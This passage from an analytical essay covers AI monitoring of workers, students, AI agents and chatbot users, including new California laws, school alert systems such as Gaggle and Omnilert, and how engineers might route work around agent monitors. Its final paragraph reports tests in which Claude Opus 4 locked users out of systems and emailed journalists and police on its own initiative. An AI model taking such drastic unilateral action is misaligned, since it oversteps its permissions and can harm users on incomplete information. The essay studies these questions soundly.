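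The law leaves several gaps:

- The reviewer may corroborate a score using the same data that produced it, such as a transcript of a call that the software misheard.
- The notice comes with the decision, and the law gives the employee no hearing beforehand.
- It covers discipline and dismissal, so a manager could still use the scores to assign shifts or set pay.
- It defines an automated system as one that issues "simplified output", such as a score or recommendation. Whether a written summary of someone's week counts is uncertain.

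The employer also has to give notice only if it relied "primarily" on the automated system, so a manager could avoid giving notice by saying that the score was only one consideration. The law offers some protection against this. Once someone has shown in a legal proceeding that the employer used an automated system for the decision, the employer has to prove that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules. But an employee who never received a notice may not know that the employer used such a system.

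Earlier versions of SB 947 gave workers the right to sue and to receive a copy of their last 12 months of data. Legislators removed the right to sue and replaced the copy with a description of the data, according to CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026). A description might tell a call-centre agent that the software used 300 recorded calls, but the agent would need the recordings to show that the software had misheard them. Enforcement now falls to the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors, and the civil penalty is $500 per violation. Newsom vetoed a similar bill in 2025, and legislators narrowed the new one in response to his objections, according to Wilson Turner Kosmo's *2026 California Legislative Summary* (2026).

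AB 1883 bans AI surveillance tools that recognise, infer or predict an employee's emotional state, and tools that collect data from the nervous system. It would not stop Burger King's Patty from counting polite phrases, though it might apply if the software started inferring mood from tone of voice.

The enacted text in GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026) expressly allows any surveillance tool that does neither of the two banned things. It does not support the objection in California Farm Bureau's *Legislature Passes Workplace Technology Restraints, Tech Displacement Notice Bills* (2026) that the bill severely restrains safety and management tools, such as productivity monitoring. The text also says the ban does not prevent an employer from using a tool "to ensure safety". A court may have to decide whether that exception would allow software that looks for anger to prevent violence.

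California's AB 1331 bans surveillance in workplace bathrooms but not in break rooms, which is much less than its supporters may have hoped for. The state already prohibited audio and video recording in bathrooms, locker rooms and changing rooms, so AB 1331 mainly extends the ban to other tools, such as location trackers, which employees may generally leave outside. GovBuddy's *AB 1331* (2026) shows that employers may still check a tool to see when someone enters and leaves, so a warehouse could still track how long workers spend in the bathroom.

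Neither AB 1883 nor AB 1331 specifies a start date, so both should take effect on 1 January 2027. *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments* gives that date as the general rule for laws passed the year before.

### European rules and bargaining

Since February 2025, the EU has banned AI systems that infer emotions at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban covers only inferences from biometric data, such as a face or voice, so it does not apply to software that judges an employee's mood from the wording of emails. AB 1883 has no such limit and appears to cover both kinds of inference. The EU's penalties are much heavier than AB 1883's, at up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover.

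The AI Act also classes systems that monitor and evaluate workers as high-risk. Employers that use them will have to inform workers and their representatives beforehand and assign competent people to oversee them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed the start of these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

Laws like these mostly restrict how an employer may use a standard it has chosen, while bargaining can give workers a say in the standard itself. A German works council could insist that a benchmark include older workers or that the employer never use it for dismissals. In the German survey described earlier, monitoring was no less stressful where councils had more influence. That is a reason to doubt that bargaining makes people feel better about monitoring, but the survey did not measure whether the councils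 won fairer targets or prevented unjust dismissals.

Bargaining helps only workers who have someone to bargain for them, and AI monitors could make it harder to organise. In a 2022 memorandum, the general counsel of the National Labor Relations Board, the US agency that enforces the right to unionise, warned that surveillance could stop workers from keeping their organising confidential. GAO reports that the agency rescinded the memorandum in February 2025. SB 947 lets a union contract waive the law if the contract protects workers from algorithmic management in some other way. A strong union could use this to negotiate better terms than the law provides, but a weak one might accept worse ones.

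| Rule | Start | What it changes | What it leaves to the employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 947 | 1 July 2027 | Who can contest discipline or dismissal | Scores used for pay, shifts or promotion |
| AB 1883 | 1 January 2027 | Who sees whom, for emotions and neural data | Scores for speed, output or wording |
| AB 1331 | 1 January 2027 | Who sees whom, in bathrooms | Break rooms and the length of bathroom visits |
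| EU emotion ban | 2 February 2025 | Who sees whom, for emotions read from the face, voice or body | Emotions inferred from text |
| EU high-risk duties | 2 December 2027 | What workers know about the system, and who oversees it | The choice of standard |
| Bargaining | Depends on the contract or national law | Who sets the standard | Workplaces with no union or council |

None of these rules makes it easier to leave, and only bargaining could easily be extended to cover the reuse of data. General privacy laws do more about reuse. According to a California Assembly analysis, Californians can direct a business to limit how it uses their sensitive personal information, a right that employees of larger companies have had since 2023. To use this right, an employee has to know that the company collects the information and be willing to raise the matter with the people who decide on promotions.

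### What to expect in offices and shops

The research predicts that in most office and shop jobs, an AI monitor will have little effect on average performance and make work slightly more stressful. Specific violations that software can check, such as theft at the till, should fall. Scores for qualities like friendliness should rise faster than customers' own opinions of the service, because workers can learn what raises their scores more easily than they can become friendlier.

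The best reason to doubt this prediction comes from Holmstrom and Milgrom's two-task model, in which rewards backfire because the employer can measure only part of the job. Software that processes whole conversations may measure more of it, such as whether a bank clerk explained a fee clearly. If so, it would draw less effort away from the parts it doesn't measure. The older studies can't settle this because most of their tools only counted or timed things.

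A trial could test this prediction. Several employers would introduce AI monitors at randomly chosen branches first, and trained listeners or mystery shoppers would rate the service at every branch without affecting anyone's pay. The trial should last at least two years, because hand-washing in the monitored hospitals kept improving until month 20 and then declined. The prediction would be wrong if monitored staff scored 0.2 standard deviations higher on average across the employers, with no rise in stress or resignations. A gain of that size at one company would not be enough to disprove it, since it lies within the range of effects that Siegel and colleagues estimated for different workplaces. Detecting the gain would take about 400 people in each group if the trial randomized individuals, and more if it randomized whole branches.

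The prediction about power is less certain because it rests on theory and individual cases. Where workers can't appeal or bargain, AI monitors should lead to more recorded infractions, more discretion for managers over whom to punish, and lower pay than at similar employers that don't use them. Evidence against this would be stable pay after employers adopt the monitors, or workers winning more disputes because the recordings support them.

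California's SB 947 will offer a partial test from July 2027. If human reviewers reject almost no automated findings, even though independent checks show that many are wrong, the law will have added paperwork without making findings easier to contest. It doesn't require employers to publish how often their reviewers reject findings, so researchers will need employers' cooperation or access to the Labor Commissioner's cases.

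## What does the evidence predict for AI monitors in schools?

Schools use AI monitors mainly to find students who may harm themselves or others. In one Kansas district, school officials dismissed almost two-thirds of the alerts they received. No independent research shows that monitoring students' accounts reduces suicide or violence. Workplace research predicts that some students will avoid the software or stop writing about their problems. Surveys and individual cases suggest this happens, but no one has measured how much help students lose as a result.

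### What schools monitor and who gets the report

In a 2023 survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, nearly nine in ten US teachers said their school monitored what students did online (Education Week, 2023). Four in ten said the monitoring extended to students' own devices, for example when a student logs in to a school account.

About 1,500 school districts use Gaggle, a service that covers roughly 6 million students. Bryan and Lurye (2025) explain how it works in *‘Why does my boyfriend hit me?’*. An algorithm scans what students write and search for on school laptops, at any hour, and on their school accounts when they use other devices. If it finds possible signs of bullying, self-harm or violence, it sends a screenshot to Gaggle's employees, who alert the school if they think the problem may be serious. If the danger seems imminent, they telephone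 the school, and in rare cases where no one answers, Gaggle may ask the police to check on the student.

Omnilert's software searches security-camera footage for objects that look like guns. The company's staff review what it flags and forward some alerts to school security officials, who decide whether to call the police. The company says more than 600 schools use the software (Matthews 2026, *What is Omnilalert?*). Other detectors scan students as they walk in.

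Exam proctoring software watches students through their webcams while they take tests at home. It typically flags events such as a second voice or a student repeatedly looking away, and a teacher or an employee of the proctoring company can then review the recording. The student described earlier who tried to sit like a mannequin was adapting to this kind of software. Laura Bergmans and three colleagues at the University of Twente tested one such program, Proctorio, on 30 computer science students and asked six of them to cheat. The software flagged none of the six. The group was small and had unusual technical skill, but the result shows that proctoring software can miss cheating even while it makes honest students sit still.

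A fourth kind of software analyses recordings of lessons, for example to measure how much of the time the teacher talks. Its report may go only to the teacher, or also to a coach or the principal.

### How students differ from workers

Workers who hate being monitored can look for another job, but children have to go to school, and their parents may not be able to refuse the software. Tim Reiland, a father of two teenagers in Owasso, Oklahoma, asked the school district whether his daughter could bring her own laptop instead of using a monitored one from the district, and was told no.

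Monitoring also continues at home, where many students use their school laptop as their private computer. Reporters who saw documents Gaggle had flagged in Vancouver, Washington, found poems, diary entries and chatbot conversations among them. Benjamin Boudreaux, an AI ethics researcher at the research organisation RAND, told Bryan and Lurye that constant adult surveillance would make it hard for teenagers to develop a private life. Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, responds that a school device is the wrong place for unlimited self-exploration, and that the school will be held liable if a student uses one to make a threat.

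Schools monitor students partly for the students' own protection, and this changes how many false alerts are acceptable. Let *p* be the share of alerts that are right, *B* the good done by reaching a student in danger, and *C* the harm done to a student who did not need the response. Responding to every alert does more good than harm when

*p* × *B* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*.

*B* has to be more than twice *C* if one alert in three is right, and more than 99 times *C* if one in a hundred is right. A short talk with a kind counsellor does little harm to a student who is fine, so a school could reasonably accept many such talks to find one student who is planning suicide. Sending armed police can do enormous harm, so an alert that justifies a talk may not justify sending police.

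### How often the alerts are right

The most detailed records come from Lawrence, Kansas, where Gaggle sent the school district more than 1,200 alerts in ten months. Lurye (2025) reports in *Schools are using AI to spy on students* that school officials considered almost two-thirds of them non-issues. More than 200 were false alarms about homework. Companies don't share these figures, so outsiders can learn them only if a district keeps track.

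| District | Monitor | Period | Alerts | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawrence, Kansas | Gaggle | Ten months | More than 1,200 | Officials dismissed almost two-thirds |
| Vancouver, Washington | Gaggle | One year | Nearly 2,200 students flagged | Many false alarms, but no overall rate |
| Owasso, Oklahoma | Gaggle | 2023–24 school year | Close to 1,000 | 281 concerned suicide and 168 harassment |
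| Polk County, Florida | Gaggle | Four years | Nearly 500 to the school safety programme | 72 involuntary hospitalisations |
| Baltimore County, Maryland | Omnilert | Two years | Thousands | Fewer than 1% required a call to police |

A third of the alerts were worth attention, which is much better than the one in twelve in the earlier example of employees leaking files. Gaggle's employees discard some alerts before the school sees them, and troubled messages from teenagers are far more common than leaks. But an alert that officials did not dismiss may still have concerned something minor. Lawrence officials say the software has detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. If there were 50 and all fell within the ten months, they would still be only about 4% of the alerts.

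The false alerts caused problems for students and staff. The Lawrence Journal-World's *New security system that monitors students’ computer use has ‘inundated’ district* reports that the superintendent apologised to staff, whom the district had not trained well enough to cope. Gaggle also flagged photography students' pictures as nudity and deleted them from the students' accounts. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, security guards took one student out of class for questioning, and she later worked out that the flagged picture was a portrait of two girls in tank tops. The district says it has since adjusted the settings.

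In Vancouver, about 10% of students were the subject of an alert within a year. At the district's arts school the figure was about one in four, perhaps because students there write more fiction. One arts school student had to see the principal over a short story with a mildly violent scene.

The districts' totals are hard to compare. Vancouver flagged about one student in ten in a year, while Polk County, with more than 100,000 students, counted about 125 alerts a year. Polk's figure covers the alerts that reached its school safety programme, so it may omit others that went to counsellors.

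### Does monitoring prevent harm?

RAND's 2023 review found only "scant evidence" of benefits or risks from AI surveillance in schools, and no comprehensive research on whether it helps prevent suicide. Boudreaux, who co-wrote it, says more alerts won't improve suicide prevention in a school with too few counsellors. Vancouver's latest Gaggle contract cost $328,036 for three school years, about as much as one extra counsellor, so a district could in principle test which helps more.

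A single school district has too few suicides for a count of deaths to show whether monitoring prevents them. If 10 in every 100,000 students died by suicide each year, a district of 22,000, about the size of Vancouver's, would expect roughly two deaths a year, and a fall from two to one could easily be chance. At the same rate, the 6 million students whom Gaggle monitors would be expected to have 600 deaths a year without monitoring. If monitoring prevented a fifth of those deaths, a comparison with 6 million similar unmonitored students would show 480 deaths against 600, a far larger difference than chance would explain.

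The students would have to be similar, though. Some districts may buy the software after an unusually bad year, and the next year would probably be better with or without it. Researchers could reduce this problem by using the restaurant study's method and comparing districts that have just started monitoring with districts that will start later.

Without such a study, the case for monitoring rests on accounts of individual students. Susan Enfield, former superintendent of the Highline district near Seattle, says a middle school student who was possibly being trafficked used Gaggle to communicate with staff, knowing that a staff member was reading. Few other channels would have let the student ask for help without appearing to contact anyone. In Vancouver, a counsellor who receives three or four alerts a month says families often had no idea their child was struggling.

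Alerts about violence are harder to judge. A student at an arts high school in West Palm Beach, Florida, learned while interviewing a teacher that two students had typed and then deleted a threat about that teacher. Lightspeed Alert, a rival to Gaggle, detected the text, and staff or police took the students away about five minutes later. The software found a threat that a person would have missed, but no one knows whether the students meant it.

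Other alerts have led to serious harm. In August 2023, a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee was chatting with friends who had been teasing her about her tan, and she made an offensive joke about killing Mexicans. Gaggle flagged the joke, and police arrested her that morning. Her family alleges in a lawsuit that officers strip-searched her and that her parents could not speak to her until the next day. A court ordered eight weeks of house arrest and 20 days at an alternative school.

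Her mother blames software that ignores context. Tennessee law also played a part. It requires schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately, so even a principal who understood the joke would have had little freedom to treat it as one. Patterson says the school did not use Gaggle as intended and should have treated the joke as a teachable moment.

The 72 hospitalisations in Polk County could count as help or as harm. Florida's Baker Act allows the authorities to have people examined against their will if they pose a danger to themselves or others. Some of the 72 students may be alive because of it. But Sam Boyd, a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center, a civil rights group, says many children remember an involuntary examination as traumatic and damaging. The district has not published what happened to the students afterwards.

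The monitoring also creates a collection of students' most private writing, which can leak. When Bryan and Lurye's newsrooms asked the Vancouver school district about its software, the district accidentally gave them access to almost 3,500 sensitive documents with students' names on them. Gaggle's links to the screenshots had no password, so that staff could open them quickly on their phones at night. The links now require a login after 72 hours.

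### The Kenwood High School case

On the evening of 20 October 2025, four students were waiting for a ride home after football practice at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. One of them, 16-year-old Taki Allen, was eating Doritos. Omnilert's software flagged a possible gun, and the company's staff passed the alert on. Baltimore County Public Schools' *Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives this timeline:

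- 7:04 pm: Omnilert issues the alert.
- 7:05 to 7:06 pm: Two school safety officials and a police department representative review the alert and cancel it.
- 7:17 pm: The principal reports the alert to the police officer assigned to the school, who calls the local precinct because the school day is over.
- 7:23 pm: The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon.

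Police drew their guns on Allen, who was holding only the bag of chips.

The human review worked and took two minutes. The mistake came from someone who had no part in that review. The district sends alerts to principals only to keep them informed, and expects them to work with its central security staff. The Banner reports that Maryland's inspector general for education, who investigated after several complaints, found that anyone enlarging the image on a phone could overlook the text message cancelling the alert. The principal reported noticing the cancellation only after watching the video, trying to reach safety staff and speaking to the police, who said officers had already cleared the grounds.

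Fifteen people received the notification, ten of them in the police department. Even rare mistakes add up when so many people can act on an alert. Suppose each recipient mistakes one cancelled alert in 10,000 for a live one and calls for help. Over 3,000 cancelled alerts, 15 recipients would make four or five mistaken calls between them, while three recipients would make about one.

The officers also received the alert without its context. Software had flagged an image and three people had judged it harmless, but the report the officers received described a suspicious person with a weapon. They might have approached the boys differently if they had known where the report came from.

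The inspector general found that the position and angle of Allen's hand triggered the alert, so the common description, that the software mistook a bag of Doritos for a gun, is too simple. An Omnilert spokesperson had blamed the lighting on the bag, and Matthews reports that the bag's reflective surface contributed.

The report also concluded that the software showed no bias, because it analyzes moving objects and does not use race or gender. But such software can still make more mistakes about some students than others, for instance if it works poorly on dark skin in dim light. Allen is Black, and his grandfather, Lamont Davis, asks whether the principal would have contacted the police about white students, which can't be determined from a finding about the software.

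According to the inspector general, Omnilert's staff filtered out 96% of the objects that the software flagged. Of the alerts they forwarded to the district between November 2023 and November 2025, fewer than 1% required a call to the police. If the two figures cover the same period, fewer than one in 2,500 of the software's detections led to a police call. Some of the other detections were replica guns or objects worth checking, so not all of them were clear errors.

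The district provided no attendance records, so investigators could not confirm that administrators had attended training on the system. The inspector general recommended regular training, a review of how many people receive alerts, and using Omnilert's app instead of text messages. The district accepted the recommendations and said it had retrained its administrators and police partners that November. Government Technology's *AI Monitoring Mistake at Baltimore Schools Sparks Controversy* reports that the district's superintendent had defended the system in the days after the incident.

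On 17 November 2026, the four students sued Omnilert, the county, the school board and individual school and police officials. Their claims go further than the official findings, and no court has ruled on them. *Omnilert Litigation*, a page by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents the students, summarises the complaint. It alleges that officers ordered all four boys to their knees at gunpoint, handcuffed them and searched them. It also alleges that the principal sent the school's officer a screenshot of the alert without checking whether the alert was still active, and that Omnilert was negligent.

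*School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026) gives more details from the complaint, which describes eight officers in at least six cars. After the officers found no weapons, one allegedly said, "It's the Omnilert", and another thanked the boys for not running away.

The complaint also says that the software gave a 90% probability that a gun was present. If that probability were accurate, nine out of ten alerts with the same score would show a gun. Fewer than 1% of forwarded alerts required the police, so either scores that high are very rare or the score is badly misleading when read as a probability.

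The students want damages and a court order barring the county and its schools from using Omnilert or similar systems until they have adequate procedures for verifying alerts and communicating cancellations. Omnilert maintains that its system worked as designed because it detected a possible threat and sent it for human review.

Gun detectors can also miss guns. In May 2026, a student injured in the January 2025 shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville sued Omnilert, alleging that its software was running but failed to detect the handgun before the attacker fired. No court has established this either. *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?* (Carder, 2026) mentions a district where an AI detector identified six real firearms. Weighing those six against cases like Kenwood would require knowing how many alerts the district received and whether staff would have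 found the guns anyway.

### The school that switched off its detector

Hempfield Area High School in Pennsylvania tested a detector called Wi-AI, which looks for hidden weapons by measuring how people and their belongings disturb Wi-Fi signals. TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026) reports that the detector kept mistaking binders, metal water bottles and battery packs for weapons. The school had hoped for 95% accuracy, but the superintendent, Mark Holtzman, told a local television station that it was "not near 95%."

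Even 95% might have been too low. If it meant the detector wrongly flagged one in 20 harmless students, a school of 2,000 would get about 100 false alerts every morning.

CurvePoint, which makes Wi-AI, says that Hempfield was a test site and that the company does not yet support everyday use of the product. The district will get its money back. WPXI's *Hempfield Area School District is adding weapons detection systems* (2026) reports that the district is spending $121,000 from a federal grant on OpenGate walk-through detectors for its five elementary schools, after two years of using them in its secondary schools.

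Hempfield tested the system against a target and stopped when it fell short, which few of the employers and schools described so far seem to have done. Gaggle would be harder to test this way. Staff can open a bag to see whether it contains a gun, but when a counsellor talks to a student who seems fine, no one can be sure whether the alert was wrong or the student was hiding something.

### Do students take their conversations elsewhere?

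Workers who knew what a monitor recorded often moved their activity to where it did not record, and students can easily do the same. Most monitoring covers school accounts and devices, so a student with a phone can write to friends through a private account. The Vancouver counsellor finds Gaggle useful for spotting students at risk of suicide or self-harm, but told Bryan and Lurye that students "find a workaround" when they realise it is reporting them.

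That is one counsellor's observation. It fits the workplace evidence well, but there are no figures on how many students do this or what they move. If it is common, a district could mistake a fall in alerts for a sign that its students are getting happier. An anonymous yearly survey about self-harm would help the district tell the difference. If alerts halved over two years while students' answers stayed the same, the students would probably have moved their conversations.

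The Highline student instead wrote where staff would see it. Some students in trouble may want an adult to notice without having to say anything face to face. Telling students plainly that staff read their accounts would make this easier, but it would also help others avoid the software.

### Do students stop seeking help in writing?

This would be a chilling effect, in which people give up lawful or useful behaviour because they think they are being watched. Reiland's daughter, Zoe, said she was "too scared to be curious" after she found out about Gaggle. She stopped searching for anything personal on her school laptop, including questions about her period.

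Survey evidence suggests she is not unusual. The Federation of American Scientists cites a CDT poll in which 61% of students with learning disabilities reported holding back what they share. People may overstate such effects when asked about them directly, and a student who keeps quiet about a teacher is harmed less than one who stops looking for a suicide helpline. The general prediction therefore has some support, but the specific claim that students seek less help is still mostly an inference.

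Monitoring may harm gay and transgender students the most. They have a higher risk of depression, and many look for support online. The Vancouver documents potentially revealed to school officials that at least six students were gay, transgender or struggling with their gender. In CDT's *Off Task* (2023), 19% of students at schools with monitoring said monitoring had outed them or someone they knew, up from 13% the year before. The 19% includes students who only knew someone who was outed, so the share who were outed themselves could be much smaller. If monitoring outs one person in a school of 1,000 and 190 students hear about it, the survey will show 19%.

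Schools have to weigh any help that students lose against the help that alerts bring. Suppose monitoring leads counsellors to 30 students who would have told no one, while 40 others stop searching for advice. Whether the school has done more good than harm depends on how serious each student's problem was and whether the 40 found advice on their phones instead. The counsellors probably won't know about the students who stopped searching.

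### Does unfair monitoring weaken trust in staff?

The best evidence from a single district comes from Durham, North Carolina, where schools began a trial of Gaggle in 2021. A teacher promised a student that an assignment about mental health would be confidential, but Gaggle then alerted school officials to something private the student had disclosed. Glenn Thompson, a classmate, said no one in the class, including the teacher, knew about the trial. An advocate told the school board that a self-harm alert had led to a student being outed to an unsupportive family. In 2023 the board voted to stop using Gaggle, partly to avoid damaging students' relationships with adults.

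The teacher had made the promise in good faith, and it was broken without the teacher doing anything. Workplace research would predict resentment here, since monitoring seems fairer to people when they know about it, and secrecy was a large part of the complaint. In the same trial, though, most staff said they found Gaggle helpful. Supervisors and the people they monitor can easily reach opposite conclusions about the same system, because staff see the alerts that helped while students hear about the ones that went wrong.

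In Lawrence, students' distrust led to a lawsuit. Student journalists complained that Gaggle scanned their reporting notes and could expose their sources to school officials. In 2025, a group of student journalists and artists sued the district over what they call unconstitutional surveillance. The Lawrence Times' *Students allege open records violations in amended lawsuit* reports that the principal then forbade the student newspaper to cover the case, and that the district's lawyer later withdrew the order. The order gave students a reason for resentment besides the software.

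Police involvement probably affects trust more than the alerts themselves do. In CDT's 2023 survey, 38% of teachers knew of a student whom police had contacted because of something the monitoring found, though, as with the outing figure, several teachers may have been thinking of the same student. Chele Pierce, a Vancouver counsellor, says that even a false alarm is a chance to meet a student and build a relationship. That is plausible when the alert leads to a friendly chat, but hard to imagine for Allen, who is now in therapy and avoids the benches where police stopped him.

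These cases show that monitoring can destroy trust, but no one has measured students' trust in staff before and after a school adopts it. The general prediction is therefore inferred from workplace research, with support from a few well-documented failures. Districts about to start monitoring could test this prediction cheaply by asking students each term whether they would tell an adult at school about a serious problem.

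### What to expect when AI analyses teaching

The workplace findings apply to teachers with fewer adjustments, and the difference between developmental and evaluative monitoring is likely to matter most. In a randomised trial published in 2023, Dorottya Demszky and colleagues studied more than 1,000 instructors on a free online programming course. Some instructors received automated feedback on how often they built on what their students said, and this group built on students' contributions 13% more than the others. The instructors were volunteers with no job at stake.

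A school could buy similar software and send teachers' scores to the principal. Workplace research predicts that teachers would then feel more anxious and be less willing to accept the software, and that some would start teaching to raise their scores. If the software counts questions, a teacher can ask more of them without making students think harder. Holmstrom and Milgrom's warning about paying teachers for test scores would apply again, because a teacher who waits silently while a child works something out may get no credit.

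To test this, a district could give the same software to all its teachers and let the principals of half the schools, chosen at random, see the results. Trained observers who did not know which principals could see the results would rate a sample of lessons in both groups. If the prediction is right, the software's scores will rise more in the schools where principals can see them, but the observers' ratings will not rise more in those schools.

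## What does the evidence predict for AI monitors in the oversight of AI agents?

AI agents are AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps, such as writing and testing a program, with little human direction. They generate far more records than anyone has time to read, so companies use other AI systems to read them and alert a safety or security team when something looks wrong. Because the records also contain what people asked the agents to do, a company that monitors its agents this way also monitors its engineers and users.

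The workplace findings should apply to these people about as well as to other workers. They also apply to the agents when the result came from rewards, arithmetic or missing information. Other results came from resentment or a sense of unfairness, and no one has established that agents have anything similar.

### What an agent's record reveals about people

Suppose an engineer asks an agent to speed up a database search. The record shows the instruction, the files the agent opened, the commands it ran and the reasoning it wrote while working towards an answer. It also shows that the engineer was working at 11 pm, pasted in a password by mistake, needed three attempts to explain the problem and told the agent to skip the slowest tests. If a colleague approved the result after forty seconds, the record may show that too.

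If an engineer tells an agent to skip tests, the monitor might alert the safety team that the agent skipped them. If the alert leaves out the engineer's instruction, the team may spend a week looking for a fault in the agent. If it includes the instruction, the alert becomes a report on an employee. The team can't avoid this problem by ignoring what people wrote, because nobody can tell whether an agent disobeyed without knowing its instructions.

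The stated purpose here is safety, and workers tend to accept monitoring for safety better than monitoring for performance appraisal. But a manager who receives the alerts could start counting them for each engineer, and the totals would be misleading. If one engineer gives agents 400 tasks a month and causes 8 alerts, while another gives them 50 tasks and causes 3, the first has more alerts but a lower alert rate (2% versus 6%).

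### How engineers and reviewers may adapt

Engineers will probably move some work to tools that the company doesn't monitor, as students do when they write on their own phones. An engineer who doesn't want a clumsy first attempt recorded might use a personal AI account, which would leave the company with confidential code outside its systems and an agent that nobody checks. The safety team would see only a fall in alerts. The company could help check whether work had become safer or had moved by tracking what share of its new code has an agent record. If alerts fall by half while that share drops from 80% to 40%, the monitored agents are causing alerts at the same rate as before.

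People are also likely to word their instructions with the monitor in mind. In studies, people presented themselves as more analytical, or wrote longer captions, when they expected an AI to judge them. A programmer who has had to explain to a security team that a "hack" is a quick, inelegant fix will probably stop using the word. Clearer instructions may help the agent, but engineers might also leave out useful admissions, such as that they don't understand part of the code and the agent should be careful with it.

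The third prediction is that engineers will experiment less, as the Chinese factory workers did when managers could see them. Safety testers could be affected most, because their job is to find out what makes an agent misbehave, and a good tester will cause more alerts than anyone else. If alerts count against people, the company will learn less about its own agents. The company could let testers register tests in advance so that the safety team expects the alerts. The factory comparison is imperfect, because an agent with access to a company's systems can do damage that no one notices for weeks. The case for recording experiments with agents is therefore stronger than the case for watching every step on an assembly line.

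Reviewers may also defer to the monitor. Most agent tasks will produce no alert, so automation bias would mostly mean assuming that work is fine because the monitor didn't flag it. A reviewer who sees "no problems found" beside a change may approve it without reading it. A company could measure this by showing the message on a random half of the changes that the monitor passed, then comparing how many faults reviewers find in each half.

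None of these predictions comes from a study of engineers whose agents are monitored by an AI. The first prediction has the most support, since truckers, call-centre workers and students all have ways to avoid a monitor and some appear to use them. The prediction about experimentation is the least certain because it relies heavily on evidence from one factory.

### When the watched person is a user

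AI companies also monitor the people who use their products. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) explains how the company handles ChatGPT conversations that may involve planned violence. Automated systems flag a conversation or account, and trained staff then read it together with the surrounding messages and any pattern in the user's behaviour. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or refer the case for fuller investigation. If the company sees an imminent and credible risk to other people, it tells the police. The company says it uses human reviewers because automated systems can pick up a worrying sign without capturing intent or nuance, and the workplace research supports this reasoning.

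The company treats suicidal users differently. CADE Project's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action* reports that the company directs them to helplines and, to respect their privacy, does not automatically refer them to the police. Parents who have linked their account to a teenager's may receive a notice in rare cases of acute distress, but they can't read the conversations.

The hardest decision is where to set the threshold for calling the police. In June 2025, OpenAI's system flagged a user who had described scenarios of gun violence over several days. About a dozen employees discussed alerting the Canadian police, but management decided against it, according to The Decoder, citing a Wall Street Journal investigation. The company banned the account. Months later, the user became the prime suspect in a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

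O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister. Reviewers had not found credible and imminent planning, which the rules then required for a referral. The company has since made its criteria more flexible, because a user planning violence may never mention a target, a weapon or a date. It would now refer the same account. O'Leary also disclosed that the user had opened a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI discovered only after the suspect's name became public.

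The software and the human reviewers had both identified the right person, so better detection would not have changed the outcome in June. A lower threshold for referral might have, but it would also lead the company to report more harmless people. Suppose reviewers read 1,000 worrying conversations in three months, and 5 of the users will go on to attack someone. A strict rule leads to 20 referrals, including 2 of the 5 attackers. A looser rule leads to 200 referrals, including 4 of them. Under the looser rule, the company reports two more attackers and 178 more people who would have hurt no one. Whether this is worthwhile depends largely on what the police do next, as with alerts about students.

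OpenAI also has more to lose from missing an attacker, which can lead to national headlines and a meeting with ministers, than from a mistaken referral, which mostly harms the user. Referrals are therefore likely to rise after each well-publicised miss, whether or not they become more accurate.

The published figures are not detailed enough to check this. OpenAI made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. The number comes from a company post of 30 October that gives no breakdown (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits*, 2026), and there is no baseline to compare it with (Rijo, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, 2026). O'Leary's letter mentions hundreds of millions of users, so the referrals concern roughly one user in a million or fewer. To judge the system, outsiders would need to know how many conversations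 the software flagged, how many the reviewers dismissed and how many referrals the police found credible. OpenAI plans to start publishing regular reports in early 2027.

The same October post announced that ChatGPT will give all users, including adults, less detail about past mass attacks, whatever their reason for asking and even when the information is available elsewhere. This means the company doesn't have to guess users' motives, but a historian will get the same reduced answer as someone planning an attack.

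A Florida case shows how context can be lost between an AI company and the police. IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese summary of a USA Today report, describes a 25-year-old man whom OpenAI reported to the FBI after he told ChatGPT in detail how he would kill his former girlfriend. In May 2026, federal agents gave a sheriff's office two months of his messages without ChatGPT's replies, so officers could not tell whether he was volunteering these plans or answering questions about them.

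In this case the missing half of the conversation probably made little difference. An officer who read the messages saw repeated rehearsal and planning, and the woman had kept screenshots of threats the defendant had sent her directly. He pleaded guilty in August to three felonies and received eight years' probation. Without a second record like her screenshots, half a conversation would be much weaker evidence.

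*Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026) argues that the law should require AI companies to report clear threats, and that an independent body of experts should review difficult cases. It accepts that such a duty might not have covered Tumbler Ridge. The independent body is the more promising half of the proposal, because experts with no product to protect would have less reason to refer people just to avoid blame. A reporting duty could go wrong as Tennessee's did, when a school had to tell the police about a 13-year-old's joke. Much would depend on how narrowly the law defined a clear threat.

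Monitoring could also discourage people from telling a chatbot about violent thoughts, including people who want help controlling them. Al-Sibai reported on the news site Futurism that many people reacted angrily when OpenAI disclosed in 2025 that it might refer users to the police, but their anger doesn't show that anyone changed what they typed. If monitoring does discourage disclosure, it may also discourage suicidal users, who could easily miss the difference between the policy on threats of violence and the one on suicide.

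The records can serve other purposes too. OpenAI's (2026) policy for government agencies allows the company to disclose user data in response to valid legal process, or when it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. A conversation that reviewers dismissed as harmless could therefore reach a government agency later in an unrelated case. Users can appeal the loss of their accounts, but this wouldn't undo a visit from the police.

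### When the agent reports the person it works for

An agent can itself act as a monitor if it sees signs of wrongdoing while doing a task. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 described tests in which the model had evidence of serious wrongdoing by users, access to a command line and an instruction to take initiative. The model often took drastic action, such as locking users out of systems or emailing journalists and law enforcement. Anthropic warned that this could misfire if the agent had incomplete or misleading information.

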